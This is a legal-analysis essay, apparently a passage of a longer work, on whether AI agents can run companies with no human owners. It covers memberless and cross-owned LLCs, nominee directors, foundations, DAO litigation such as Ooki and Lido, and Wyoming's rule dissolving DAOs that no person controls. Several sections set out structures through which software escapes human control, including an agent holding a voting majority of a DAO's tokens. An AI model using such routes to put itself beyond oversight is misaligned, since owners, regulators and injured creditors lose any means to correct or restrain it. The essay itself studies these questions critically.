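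The history is a fair reply to the claim that courts never let business forms outgrow their original purpose, but it is weaker evidence of what legislatures want now. Vermont's law deals with how an LLC governs itself and does not eliminate its owners. Delaware's 2026 draft on companies managed by AI agents would dissolve such a company when it had no member, so its drafters were evidently willing to let software run a business but still wanted somebody to own it.

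### Whose agreement is it?

The uniform act describes an operating agreement as an agreement "of all the members". After the founder leaves, there are no members, so it is unclear whose agreement it is. Under the Delaware Code, a single-member company's agreement is not unenforceable merely because there is only one party, but Delaware has no equivalent rule for agreements with no remaining party.

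This objection is weaker than it looks. The founder was a member when she made the agreement, and a legal document does not generally lose its effect because its author is gone. A will, for example, takes effect only after its author dies. In Delaware the agreement also binds the company itself, which still exists. If a uniform-act state allows a company to have no members for 90 days, something must govern it then, and the existing agreement is the obvious candidate.

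A harder problem is that there may be nobody who can change the agreement. Suppose the translation company's agreement requires it to take payment through a particular service, and the service shuts down. The members of an ordinary LLC would choose another, but the software running this one might have no authority to do so.

The founder can plan for the problem, because the 2006 text of the uniform act lets an agreement set "the means and conditions" for its own amendment. She might let an outside lawyer approve changes that the software proposed. But the more freely the lawyer could rewrite the agreement, the more he would control the company, and she left so that no person would control it. If she gave that power to the software instead, it could remove any limits she had placed on it.

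If she gave it to nobody, the company might become unable to do business or to close. A court can dissolve an LLC that can no longer practicably follow its agreement, but only at the request of a member under the uniform act, or of a member or manager under Delaware's statute. The state can still dissolve a company administratively, and the uniform act does not let an agreement prevent this. Bayern acknowledges the danger of "dead-hand control", in which the wishes of someone long gone continue to bind an organisation. He regards it as a reason to regulate abuses, not to deny that the company exists.

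Without members, the operating agreement may also be hard to enforce. If it requires the company to give a tenth of its income to a refugee charity, and the payments stop after a software update, members would normally object. Delaware's statute expressly allows the founder to give the charity a right to enforce that clause, even though the charity is not a party to the agreement. If she does not, there may be nobody with both a reason and a right to complain.

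Outsiders are in a better position than the charity. A tenant who loses money because of a mistranslated lease has a claim against the company, whether or not it has members. The software must be able to recognise a lawsuit and hire a lawyer, or the company will lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer from the start, with authority only to defend the company. His 2014 paper also proposed that states wanting to allow such companies could require each company to pay an annual fee, provide an electronic address for legal papers, and satisfy any judgments against it in order to stay in business.

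### What would a court do?

Courts sometimes refuse to apply the literal words of a statute if the result would be absurd. Scherer expects them to do so here. Bayern agrees that judges should avoid absurd results, but thinks they would find it difficult to say what is absurd about a particular company.

He imagines a robot that uses an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that the owner is a company with no members. They may dislike this, but it has done them no legal wrong. The seller received the full price and has no obvious right to take the house back. A court that declared the company invalid would also have to decide who owned the house. If the company ran an online business, the court might have to consider millions of completed transactions.

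The argument works well against neighbours, but other people are more likely to sue. Suppose the translation company has built up $2 million when the founder dies, and she neglected to give up her economic rights. Her children inherit those rights. They would have reason to argue that the company dissolved 90 days after she withdrew, because they could then claim what was left after the creditors had been paid. They could argue this on the narrow ground that the agreement had not validly displaced the ordinary rule, and the uniform act gives transferees a way to bring the winding-up before a court.

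A judge could rule that a memberless LLC had dissolved without undoing any past sale, because a dissolved company can still own property and complete its transactions. For the same reason, a customer who owed the company $500 would still owe the money. This weakens Bayern's suggestion that dissolution would lead to chaos.

Bayern further argues that courts might never find out that an LLC has no members. Operating agreements are private, and a company does not have to show its agreement to someone who sells it a house. The people behind the company could also rewrite the agreement when trouble came, or falsely name somebody as a member. These are reasons the law might be hard to enforce, but they do not make the company lawful. Relying on them would also be odd for a founder who used an LLC mainly to gain access to the courts.

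His more persuasive point is that a ban on memberless companies would be easy to avoid, since a founder could keep a member who had no real power. A court that saw no practical difference between the two arrangements might see little reason to forbid only one. But it might also decide that the legislature required a member and that judges should not waive the requirement.

Bayern's 2019 essay cites no ruling on a deliberately memberless LLC and treats any challenge as hypothetical. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* describes a related version, in which two LLCs own each other, and says it would work only if the courts upheld it. LoPucki (2018) is more confident, accepting in *Algorithmic Entities* that Bayern has shown how to give an algorithm legal personhood, though he considers the consequences dangerous.

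A cautious founder would therefore choose a state that follows the uniform act closely, explicitly exclude the 90-day rule, and give up her economic rights. She would then have a respectable legal argument that the company could continue, but she could not promise a bank or a large customer that a court would accept it.

### Would a legal form make AI easier to control?

Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the zero-member LLC to a wider scientific audience in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), a short article in *Science*. They argued that AI systems might soon enter the legal system as subjects that no human directs, and that the law was readier for this than many people believed. Their main contribution was to treat the company as a possible means of control, since regulators and injured people can pursue the legal entity that an AI system operates through. They also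 wanted researchers to build knowledge of the law into AI agents and to train other AI systems to check that those agents complied with it.

Governments have a reason to tolerate memberless LLCs even if they give no weight to the software's interests. A claimant is better off pursuing a company that has a name, an address for legal papers and assets of its own than a program that trades from its own cryptocurrency wallet. The advantage is smaller when the alternative is a company with a human owner who can shut the software down.

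The threat of a lawsuit also works differently on a company with no members. An owner who might lose her investment has a reason to supervise the business, but a memberless company has no such owner. The software will avoid liability only if its designers built it to. If the translation company has $400 in its account when it loses a $30,000 lawsuit, the tenant will collect at most $400, unless the company has insurance or somebody else is personally liable.

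## Can a company have members who hold no power?

If a court requires every LLC to have a member, the founder can supply one who has no say in the business, and the operating agreement still binds the company to the software's decisions. How much control people lose depends on who the member is. A founder who becomes the member and only promises not to interfere keeps considerable power. If two companies own each other, there may be no person who controls either of them.

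### One person who promises not to interfere

The founder of the translation business could remain the sole member of her LLC and use the operating agreement to put the translation agent in charge. Bayern regards this as fragile because it depends on her continued cooperation. By default, a sole member can rewrite that agreement whenever she likes. If the company has saved $200,000, she could remove the software from control and, after providing for the company's debts, pay herself the rest.

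A member can limit her own power to some extent by making any amendment depend on an outsider's approval. She could also sign a separate contract not to interfere, but somebody has to be able to enforce it. If she signs it with her own LLC, the software running the company would have to detect the breach and hire a lawyer before she switched it off. It would be better to sign it with a charity that receives part of the LLC's income, although she and the charity could still agree to cancel the contract and split the money.

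If she died, the company would have no members, and its survival would depend on whether the agreement had validly overridden the 90-day rule.

### A thousand members who cannot agree

Bayern's more elaborate suggestion uses what political scientists call *vetogates*, points at which somebody can block a decision. He imagines an LLC with 1,000 members around the world, chosen largely at random and each paid a small sum to join. The agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or amendment, and 20 are paid another small sum to promise in advance to vote no on everything. Eleven no votes would be enough to block a proposal, so the founder has some margin. Four people who all support the project could achieve much the same by requiring unanimous consent to overrule the software and promising each other not to interfere or seek dissolution.

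Corporate law once made such schemes difficult. Courts scrutinised shareholders' voting agreements, and corporations had to hold annual shareholder meetings. LLC statutes usually don't require meetings, and they let members set the voting rules.

Any one of the thousand could still ask a court to dissolve the company because its members were deadlocked. Judges rarely agree to this. A New York appeals court held in 2010 that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company can no longer operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. If software runs the company well without its members, deadlock would not justify dissolving it. A member who could show that the software was defrauding customers would have a better case. The uniform act does not let an operating agreement remove the right to bring such a case, and a court might well refuse to enforce a private promise not to bring one.

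The members will probably stay passive while they have little to gain. But if the company accumulates $20 million, that comes to $20,000 each, and somebody will have a reason to find the others and buy off those who promised to vote no. The agreement could deny members any share of the profits, but 990 of them could amend that clause too.

Members who cannot overrule the software that runs their company also cannot easily fix it when something goes wrong, so well-intentioned repairs are nearly as hard as in a company with no members.

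### Two companies that own each other

Cross-ownership leaves no human members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with herself as the only member of each, and gives both an operating agreement that requires them to follow the software's decisions. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and she withdraws from both, leaving each company as the other's only member.

LoPucki doubted that the New York and uniform statutes allow permanently memberless LLCs, but he thought this version, which he calls a "dyad", would probably work in all or nearly all US states, because their LLC statutes let one company be a member of another. Even Scherer, as Bayern reads him, does not dispute that such workarounds would function in practice.

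Corporations would have trouble using this arrangement because Delaware's corporation statute bars a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent. Without that rule, directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and A and B would not need to vote anyway, because their agreements put the software in charge.

Nobody inside the pair can stop the software, but creditors can still sue either company, regulators can act against it, and the state can dissolve it. Each company distributes any profit to the other, so the money stays in the pair until the software spends it. The founder has a claim only if she did not give up her economic rights when she withdrew.

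However, the two companies depend on each other. If B doesn't pay its annual fee and the state eventually cancels its certificate, A loses its only member. The software could form a third company to replace B if it detected the problem in time. A judge might also decide that the legislature intended to require a real owner and that two shell companies don't meet that requirement. The wording of the statutes gives little support for that reading, and Bayern cites no ruling either way.

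### Trusts and foundations

Some arrangements have no owners by design. A foundation is property that someone has dedicated to a purpose and that the law treats as a legal person. In a trust, a trustee holds property for beneficiaries or for a charitable purpose. LoPucki adds that a California nonprofit corporation can have no members, in which case its directors choose their own successors.

These forms have no owners, but people are still in charge of them. Software cannot be a trustee, and a human trustee who blindly obeyed it could breach her duties to the beneficiaries, who can sue her. A company directed by software might serve as trustee instead, but someone would have to own that company.

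In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann responded to Bayern from the standpoint of Swiss law and considered the foundation the most promising form. A Swiss foundation could own the software, and its purpose could be whatever the software is programmed to do, so long as that purpose is not for profit. He also questioned whether many people would want a company that nobody owned. He suggested that once software can run a business, there may be more demand for businesses with human owners, who will expect a say.

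Häusermann then joined Bayern, Burri and three other scholars in a comparison of several countries. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* reports that a Swiss foundation must have a board of human trustees, and that the government requires at least three. A public authority supervises the foundation permanently. It can run a business but cannot seek profit for its own sake, and it must benefit somebody, even if only the general public. A foundation that used software to archive the web would qualify, but one that existed only to keep the software running might be invalid because it would benefit nobody.

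The trustees can therefore overrule the software, and the supervising authority oversees the trustees. The foundation's money must go to its purpose, so neither the founder nor the trustees can take it. Trustees who defer to the software on everything risk personal liability for its decisions, which gives them a reason to check what it does.

### Corporations and their human directors

Bayern ruled out American corporations because he thought their directors must be human. LoPucki disagreed, because Delaware's statute requires a board to manage the company "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation. He tested his reading by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate replaces the board with BA 230 LLC as manager. Delaware accepted the filing. The Model Business Corporation Act likewise lets shareholders agree to eliminate the board,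 and a sole shareholder can do so alone.

The statutory text supports LoPucki, and other scholars read the Delaware provision the same way. The successful filing is weaker evidence, because a state office that accepts a document has not ruled on whether it would survive a lawsuit. Large investors would also be wary of a corporation without a board.

A more conventional route is to hire a *nominee director*, a person who agrees, typically by contract, to follow instructions and to resign on request. Supplying nominees is an established trade in offshore centres, where journalists found two people who had each been listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. A software-run company that held most of a Delaware corporation's shares could also remove the corporation's directors at any time by written consent.

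The law still requires every director to act in what she believes are the corporation's best interests, whatever she has promised in private. Until somebody removes her, she can refuse an order, call in a lawyer or tell the bank to stop a payment. She could also steal, although the company could sue her for it. Unlike any one of Bayern's thousand members, a nominee director has powers even if she doesn't intend to use them.

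The United Kingdom is stricter, requiring every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Parliament passed a complete ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it had not come into force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017. British law also recognises the "shadow director", a person whose instructions the official directors usually follow, and requires companies to disclose any they have. The definition does not cover software, which is not a person, but it might cover somebody who used software to give orders.

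### English, German and Swiss law

Bayern and colleagues found nothing as flexible as the American LLC in any of the three systems. The closest English form is the limited liability partnership (LLP), which needs no board and whose members can decide by private agreement how it runs. An LLP must have at least two members, but both can be companies. The members could agree to treat the software's acts as the LLP's own and then let the software run the business. If the members are English companies, each still needs a human director, but if they are American LLCs, there might be no human involved.

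The scholars also considered an LLP whose two members withdraw at the same moment. The statute makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP trade for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would remain. The law does not dissolve the LLP automatically, but it would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. It also could not file valid accounts without members to sign them, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. The scholars judged it safer to keep two members.

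German lawyers have argued about the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. A GmbH, the German counterpart of an LLC, can lose its last member by accident, for example when the sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Max Hachenburg, who began the debate, thought such a company could continue indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections has been that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that software could make them, but they concluded that a human would still have to "chaperone" the software because a GmbH's directors must be natural persons.

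Swiss law blocks more of the workarounds. A company may not own all of its own shares, whether directly or through a subsidiary, so a pair like A and B is impossible. Software may make management decisions, but every company needs at least one human on its governing body. If a director delegated everything to software, the courts might hold him liable as if he had made each decision himself. A shareholder could promise to cover his losses, which might make the job attractive to someone willing to leave every decision to the software.

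### Does a powerless member make any difference?

In his 2019 summary, Bayern questions whether there is "really a difference" between an LLC with no members and one with thousands who can act only unanimously. He also argues that permitting memberless companies adds little risk, because software with one person's cooperation can already do nearly everything such a company would allow.

LoPucki replies that removing the human being matters a great deal. Almost any person would refuse to commit some cruelties that software may carry out. The threat of prison and shame from friends can also restrain a person. Software can copy itself into a new company within hours, while a human controller must recruit and motivate somebody to run each copy.

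These are reasons to want a person with power, and a nominal member has almost none. Threatening one of the thousand members with prison would achieve nothing if she could not change what the software did. LoPucki's own definition of an algorithmic entity includes companies where people sign the papers but have no right or ability to control the algorithm.

A better guide than the list of members is what the software does in the business. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, sorts companies into three groups by how much of their operations and management they have automated:

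- *Traditional Plus* companies use AI as a tool. Uber's software matches drivers with riders, but a board of directors still governs Uber.
- *Distributed Business Entities* use software to coordinate people in place of managers. Some have owners who run the business directly through it. Others have none, such as Plantoid, a metal sculpture that collects cryptocurrency from admirers and, when it has enough, invites artists to propose another sculpture.
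- *Autonomous Entities* leave both operations and management to code. Her example is Metronome, which manages a cryptocurrency, though people still maintain its software.

In *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Reyes suggests that a company's legal rights should depend on which group it belongs to. The first group would keep the rights corporations have now. The second would get fuller rights, because people are acting together through the software. Autonomous Entities would get limited personhood, meant to protect people from the company and to stop others from abusing it.

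On this approach, the thousand-member LLC and the cross-owned pair belong with the company that has no members. The founder's one-member LLC is harder to place, because she can take back control at any time. Reyes also doubts that any company will soon run without human help, since software needs regular updates. Bayern and colleagues observe that the programmer who supplies those updates may have more influence than anyone else, yet company law gives programmers no formal role.

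Bayern is therefore right about cross-ownership, mostly right about the thousand members, and wrong about a founder who can still rewrite the agreement. A member has some power if it can do anything without the others' consent. Each of the thousand can at least ask a judge to dissolve the company if they have evidence of fraud. In the cross-owned pair, B is the only member who could bring that case against A, and the same software directs both companies.

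## Do DAO laws allow a company without people?

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that uses smart contracts to hold its funds and apply some or all of its rules. Several US states and the Marshall Islands have passed laws that let DAOs register as legal entities. Wyoming's 2021 law allowed DAOs to be "algorithmically managed", but the state amended it a year later, and a Wyoming DAO must now dissolve if no human being controls it.

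### How a DAO works

Most DAOs give votes to whoever holds their tokens, which people can usually buy and sell. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Lido, one large DAO of this kind, operates. The court relied mostly on an investor's complaint, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage.

Ethereum pays people to check new transactions, but each must deposit at least 32 ether, worth about $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools deposits from many users and passes them to operators who do the checking. The users get 90% of the rewards, and the operator and Lido get 5% each. According to the complaint, Lido had more than $30 billion on deposit, which would earn it around $50 million a year.

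Lido's three founders created a billion voting tokens in 2020. They put 36% of the tokens into the DAO's treasury and gave the rest to themselves and early investors. Token holders choose the operators, and those with more tokens have more votes.

A typical DAO decision starts with a proposal, such as paying a security firm $200,000 to look for errors in the code. Token holders argue about it online, then vote by signing with their private keys. If the proposal passes, the smart contract that holds the treasury can send the money by itself, so there is no treasurer who could refuse. Many DAOs instead rely on a few people with special keys to carry out the token holders' decisions.

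The word "autonomous" is therefore a little misleading. Fixed code applies a rule that somebody chose earlier, such as Lido's division of the rewards. In a token vote, the voters decide, and the code only counts the votes and carries out the result. An AI system that picked Lido's operators would exercise judgment, which neither the fixed code nor the vote-counting code does. If the founder of the translation business turned it into a DAO, a smart contract might divide each $60 payment, token holders might vote on whether to offer Spanish, and the translation agent might choose the freelancers.

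An AI agent could also vote, because a smart contract checks only that a vote carries the right signature. If the founder moved 6,000 of the DAO's 10,000 tokens into a wallet whose key only the agent had, the agent would win every vote that needed a simple majority. The transfer would not require a filing with the state.

### Ooki DAO and bZx

Many DAOs have no legal wrapper because they have never registered. American courts have mostly allowed lawsuits against them anyway, despite what their founders may have hoped, because under old legal categories a group of people can be an entity without filing any paperwork.

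From 2019, bZeroX LLC ran software on Ethereum that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held "administrator keys", which allowed it to change the code, pause trading and direct the funds in the smart contracts. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote to do the same things. The software kept working as before and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

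The founders and their LLC settled with the CFTC in September 2022. The CFTC also sued the DAO, calling it an "unincorporated association", roughly a group of people who join together for a common purpose without a charter. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the agency's theory that anyone who voted their Ooki tokens to affect a governance decision had voluntarily taken part in the group and so belonged to it.

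Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale told Blockworks, in *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable.

In June 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled by default for the regulator in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association under both state and federal law. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently barred the DAO from further violations. He also ordered the removal of its website, observing that this might be the only way to make the ban effective.

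The CFTC's *Release Number 8715-23* (2023) called the decision precedent-setting, which is an overstatement because it was a default judgment. In a default case, the court accepts the claimant's factual allegations without a defendant to test them. The court did consider the legal question, though. Four outside groups filed briefs, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. Several of the groups argued that Ooki DAO was not an association, and the judge rejected their arguments. Paradigm's brief described a DAO as "a way to organize people", which gives little support to the claim that no people were involved.

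A second case about the same software, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, went further on liability. People who had lost cryptocurrency in a 2021 hack of it sued the DAO, along with founders and investors connected to the DAO. According to *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?*, Judge Larry Alan Burns found in 2023 that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a general partnership under California law.

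General partners are personally liable for the firm's debts, and a claimant can usually pursue any one of them for the whole amount. Suppose a DAO is a general partnership with 400 partners, and its carelessness lets hackers steal $2 million. The victims could pursue the richest partner they can find for the full sum, instead of collecting $5,000 from each partner. She would then have to recover what she could from the others.

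### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. He sued the Lido DAO in December, arguing that the tokens were securities it should have registered with the federal government. He also sued four investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz, Dragonfly and Robot Ventures, claiming that they were partners in Lido and so liable for what it did.

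Lido did not respond. Instead, a company called Dolphin CL, LLC, appeared and argued that Lido was only a set of programs on a blockchain, that no one owned or operated it, and that software cannot be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria noted that it was unclear what entitled Dolphin to speak for Lido, but considered the argument anyway.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions through votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Dolphin replied that the votes were just "polls" and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. The judge pointed out that this was circular, since the dispute was about whether Lido was a legal entity. Samuels was also suing the group that operated this particular copy of the code, not the code itself, which anyone could copy.

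Under California law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". The founders allegedly set Lido up to earn fees and planned to share them eventually with token holders. These allegations were enough for the case to continue.

The judge then considered each investor separately and kept three in the case. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, and Lido's website credited it with contributing to research and writing code. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had spent $25 million and used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. The judge dismissed Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little more than that Lido had called it a strategic partner and that it had taken part in one purchase of tokens.

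These rulings do not settle who the partners are, because the judge was deciding only whether Samuels's allegations, if true, would support a claim. He thought that evidence might narrow the partnership to the founders, or widen it to everyone who had voted or even held a token. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says that the case may still fail, but adds that the investors could have avoided the problem by forming a proper legal entity.

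California has not offered DAOs an easier way to do so. State Assembly member Matt Haney introduced a bill to create a special form for decentralized nonprofit associations, but it died in the legislature.

Dolphin's argument would be stronger for a DAO that really had no staff, voters or investors, because partnerships and associations are both made up of persons. If the founder of the translation business put her agent behind a set of smart contracts, gave up all her tokens and walked away, there might be nobody left to form either one. A claimant would again have to look for whoever had deployed the software or was profiting from it. The cases therefore make it risky to join a DAO that has no legal wrapper, but they do little about a program that runs without people.

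### Wyoming's "algorithmically managed" companies

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) lets a DAO form as an LLC by stating in its *articles of organization*, the company's founding document, that it is a DAO. The state's ordinary LLC statute covers anything the act does not. The company's name must include "DAO" or "LAO", and its articles must warn that members may have fewer rights than members of other LLCs.

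The articles could make a DAO either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed". In an algorithmically managed DAO, management belonged to "the smart contract" unless the articles or operating agreement provided otherwise. Wyoming gave the manager's job directly to code, whereas Bayern's approach had needed an operating agreement that obliged the company to follow the code.

The 2021 act further weakened the position of members in an algorithmically managed DAO. Its definition of "membership interest" and its rule allowing a majority of members to dissolve the company covered only member-managed DAOs. Members of an algorithmically managed DAO could perhaps have dissolved it under the ordinary LLC statute, but that requires every member to agree, so one member could block the others.

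The act required every DAO to have "one (1) or more members", and it allowed an algorithmically managed DAO to form only if its smart contracts could be updated. The second requirement is sensible, since code that nobody can change cannot be repaired, but the act did not specify who must be able to make the changes. A smart contract that accepted updates only from another program would seem to have satisfied that requirement.

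The member did not have to be human either. Legislative staff suggested in an early draft, the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), that the committee consider whether an entity could hold a membership interest in an algorithmically managed DAO. The final act did not address the question, but other Wyoming statutes do. The LLC act, in the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 1*, defines a member as a "person", and the general definition of "person" in Justia's *2021 Wyoming Statutes* (2021) includes corporations and "any other association or entity". So an ordinary LLC could be the only member of a DAO.

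For its first year, Wyoming's law came close to permitting a DAO with no human in it. The founder of the translation business could have formed an algorithmically managed DAO with another LLC as its only member, and nothing in the DAO act itself required a person behind that LLC.

### The 2022 amendments

The legislature revised the law in March 2022. Supporters said the bill better described how people join, leave and vote in DAOs, according to Government Technology (2022). The bill also addressed the possibility that humans might no longer control a DAO.

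The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed the choice between member and algorithmic management. The articles must now state how the members will manage the DAO, "including to what extent the management will be conducted algorithmically". Members can manage the DAO by themselves or together with the smart contracts, but the smart contracts can no longer manage it alone. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) explains the change as a move from two categories to a matter of degree.

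A company could still state in its articles that software will make 99% of its decisions. The act sets no upper limit and doesn't require members to review anything the software does. But every smart contract the DAO uses must now be updatable, and a majority of members can dissolve any DAO.

The larger change added two events that dissolve a DAO. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Title 17*, a DAO now dissolves when all its members have withdrawn or when it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". The second provision was still in force in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114*.

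A working draft shows that the drafters were thinking about DAOs that no human controls. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) would have let any interested person petition the secretary of state, who would have had 90 days to investigate. A staff comment describes the procedure as a possible way to trigger dissolution if no human remained in control and the regular ways of dissolving the DAO did not work. The legislature moved the procedure to the courts, so any "interested party" can now ask a judge to dissolve a DAO, and the judge must do so if one of the events listed in the law has happened.

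This lets more people bring a case than the uniform LLC act does, since that act generally requires a member to bring it. The Wyoming statute does not define "interested party", but an unpaid freelancer or a tenant with a mistranslated lease would have a good argument for being one.

### Duties, votes and withdrawal

Apart from the rule on human control, members of a DAO have few legal duties. Unless the articles or operating agreement impose more, they owe no fiduciary duties to the company or to one another. A *fiduciary duty* is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must. Members only have to deal fairly and in good faith under their agreement. A founder who holds every token may therefore let the software run unsupervised for years without breaching any duty to the DAO, although injured outsiders might still have claims against her for carelessness.

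If a DAO requires every member to contribute cryptocurrency to join, votes are by default proportional to contributions, so a member who put in 30 of the DAO's 40 ether has three-quarters of the votes. If it doesn't require this of every member, each member has one vote. The articles or the smart contracts can replace either rule.

The 2022 amendments also made it harder to gather a majority. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 votes. Under the 2021 defaults, 501 had to be cast and more than half of those had to be in favor, so 251 votes could be enough to dissolve a member-managed DAO. The current law counts all eligible votes, including those of people who never log in, so dissolution takes 501 unless the company's documents set a different figure. Because token holders are often passive, members who want to stop a program that is causing problems might not get enough people to vote, even though all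 of them legally could.

A DAO also dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. This rule ends abandoned projects, but not businesses that software keeps active. A translation agent that took one order a month would seem to be taking actions, even if no human had looked at it since it started.

Leaving a DAO is easier than leaving an ordinary LLC. Unless its documents say otherwise, a member leaves by disposing of all the tokens or other property that give her a vote or a share of the money. A member who withdraws also forfeits her economic rights, which the founder of a memberless LLC has to give up separately. A founder who transferred her last token to another LLC would be out of the DAO completely, and that LLC would be the DAO's member.

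If she sent the token to a wallet that only the software controlled, the software would not become a member, because it is not a person in Wyoming. Either she would still own the token, with the software holding it for her, or the DAO would lose its last member and have to dissolve. The Wyoming Legislature's *Article 7* gives an ordinary LLC 90 days to find a new member, but the DAO statute gives no such period when all the members have withdrawn.

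### When is a human in control?

The scheme now depends on the meaning of "control", which the DAO statute does not define. A natural starting definition is that a person controls a company if she can make it do some things and stop it doing others. A founder who holds all the tokens clearly has control by this definition, even if she never uses them. It is harder to decide who has control when a company has a great many members.

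Read literally, the statute requires "at least one" natural person who controls the DAO. But a successful DAO may have 10,000 token holders, none with more than 1% of the votes, so no single holder controls it. Under that reading, the statute would dissolve the most decentralized DAOs, which the legislature cannot have wanted from a law written to attract DAOs. A court would probably read it to mean that natural persons must control the DAO collectively.

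That reading is sensible, but it could still allow nominal members. Bayern's thousand members, who can act only if 990 agree, could be described as jointly controlling their company. A judge who looked only at their legal rights might decide that they could act if they wanted to, while one who looked at how the company works would see that they can't do anything in practice. The policy behind the amendment favours looking at how the company works, since the staff were worried about whether a human "remained in control", not about whose name was in the records.

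Two DAOs that own each other would be more vulnerable to a challenge. Each has a member, as the statute requires, but if software makes the decisions for both, no natural person controls either. An interested party who could prove this should win. So the 2022 amendment blocks the arrangement that is most promising under ordinary LLC law.

The founder could try to comply by keeping an emergency switch, such as a key that lets her pause the smart contracts. In *Ooki*, administrator keys of this kind were part of the evidence that the token holders ran the software. A key that could only pause the business for a day would be weaker evidence of control than one that could replace its code.

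She would also have to make sure the code recognises her powers. In a Wyoming DAO, the smart contract generally prevails over the articles, and the articles prevail over the operating agreement. The drafting staff asked in the early version whether this authorised code to violate the articles, and the final act exempted only some formal requirements from the rule. If the articles give the founder a veto but the code has no way of accepting one, the code may prevail. She could then lose legal control of the company because of a programming decision, and that loss would be a reason to dissolve it.

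A DAO's articles are public and must identify every smart contract that directly runs it. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) allows the identifier to be a web address or the contract's blockchain address, and requires an amendment whenever the identifier changes. The articles must also be amended whenever the smart contracts change, though the staff had doubted that this rule would be practical.

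These disclosures were designed for code that runs on a blockchain, and an AI model normally runs elsewhere. A smart contract might only carry out instructions that have a particular signature. Its owner could then replace the model that sends the instructions, or stop supervising it, without changing the smart contract. Anyone checking the public record would see the same address. Wyoming's definition of a smart contract includes "code, script or programming language relying on a blockchain", which is broad enough that a court might stretch it to cover the model, but AI does not appear in the statute.

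### A hundred members and no dividends

In 2024 Wyoming added a second legal form for DAOs, the *decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association*. It suits groups like Lido that might otherwise be treated as partnerships. Membership alone does not make a person liable for the association's debts, and the association can sue and own property in its own name.

The association must have at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. Their agreement need not be in writing, since a court can infer it from what they do. The association may run a profitable business, but must spend the profits on its purpose and cannot pay them out as dividends. It can pay people reasonable amounts for their services, and the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) includes voting among those services.

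The association can choose *administrators* to carry out particular tasks, but it does not have to have any. Administrators must be persons, so software cannot hold the post, and they act at the direction of the members. The association's governing principles can consist partly of smart contracts and can make its blockchain software impossible to change. Wyoming does not allow a DAO that is an LLC to make its software unchangeable.

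A business with no owners would lose nothing by being unable to pay dividends. Bayern's vending machines could serve a nonprofit purpose, such as keeping a town supplied with cheap food. The obstacle is finding a hundred members. Each must have a right to help choose administrators or develop the association's policies, so even people who sign up for a free token and forget about it would have a vote.

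Some of the hundred members might not be human. The act calls a member a "person", and if Wyoming's general definition applies, that includes companies, so someone could form 100 LLCs and enrol them all. A court might doubt that 100 shell companies controlled by one program had joined "by mutual consent", as the act requires. Each LLC would also need its own registered agent and annual filings, which would make this approach more expensive than in a company that needs only one member.

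Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-32-114* lists a drop below 100 members among the grounds for dissolving the association. Under the 2026 amendments, however, an association that meets the rules for an ordinary nonprofit association automatically becomes one instead, unless its governing principles provide otherwise.

### Other DAO statutes

Tennessee followed Wyoming's original model in 2022. Its "decentralized organizations" are LLCs that can be managed by members or by smart contracts, an option Wyoming has since withdrawn. The Marshall Islands also allows DAOs to register as LLCs, and its 2022 act likewise started from a company that has members but can be managed partly or wholly by algorithms.

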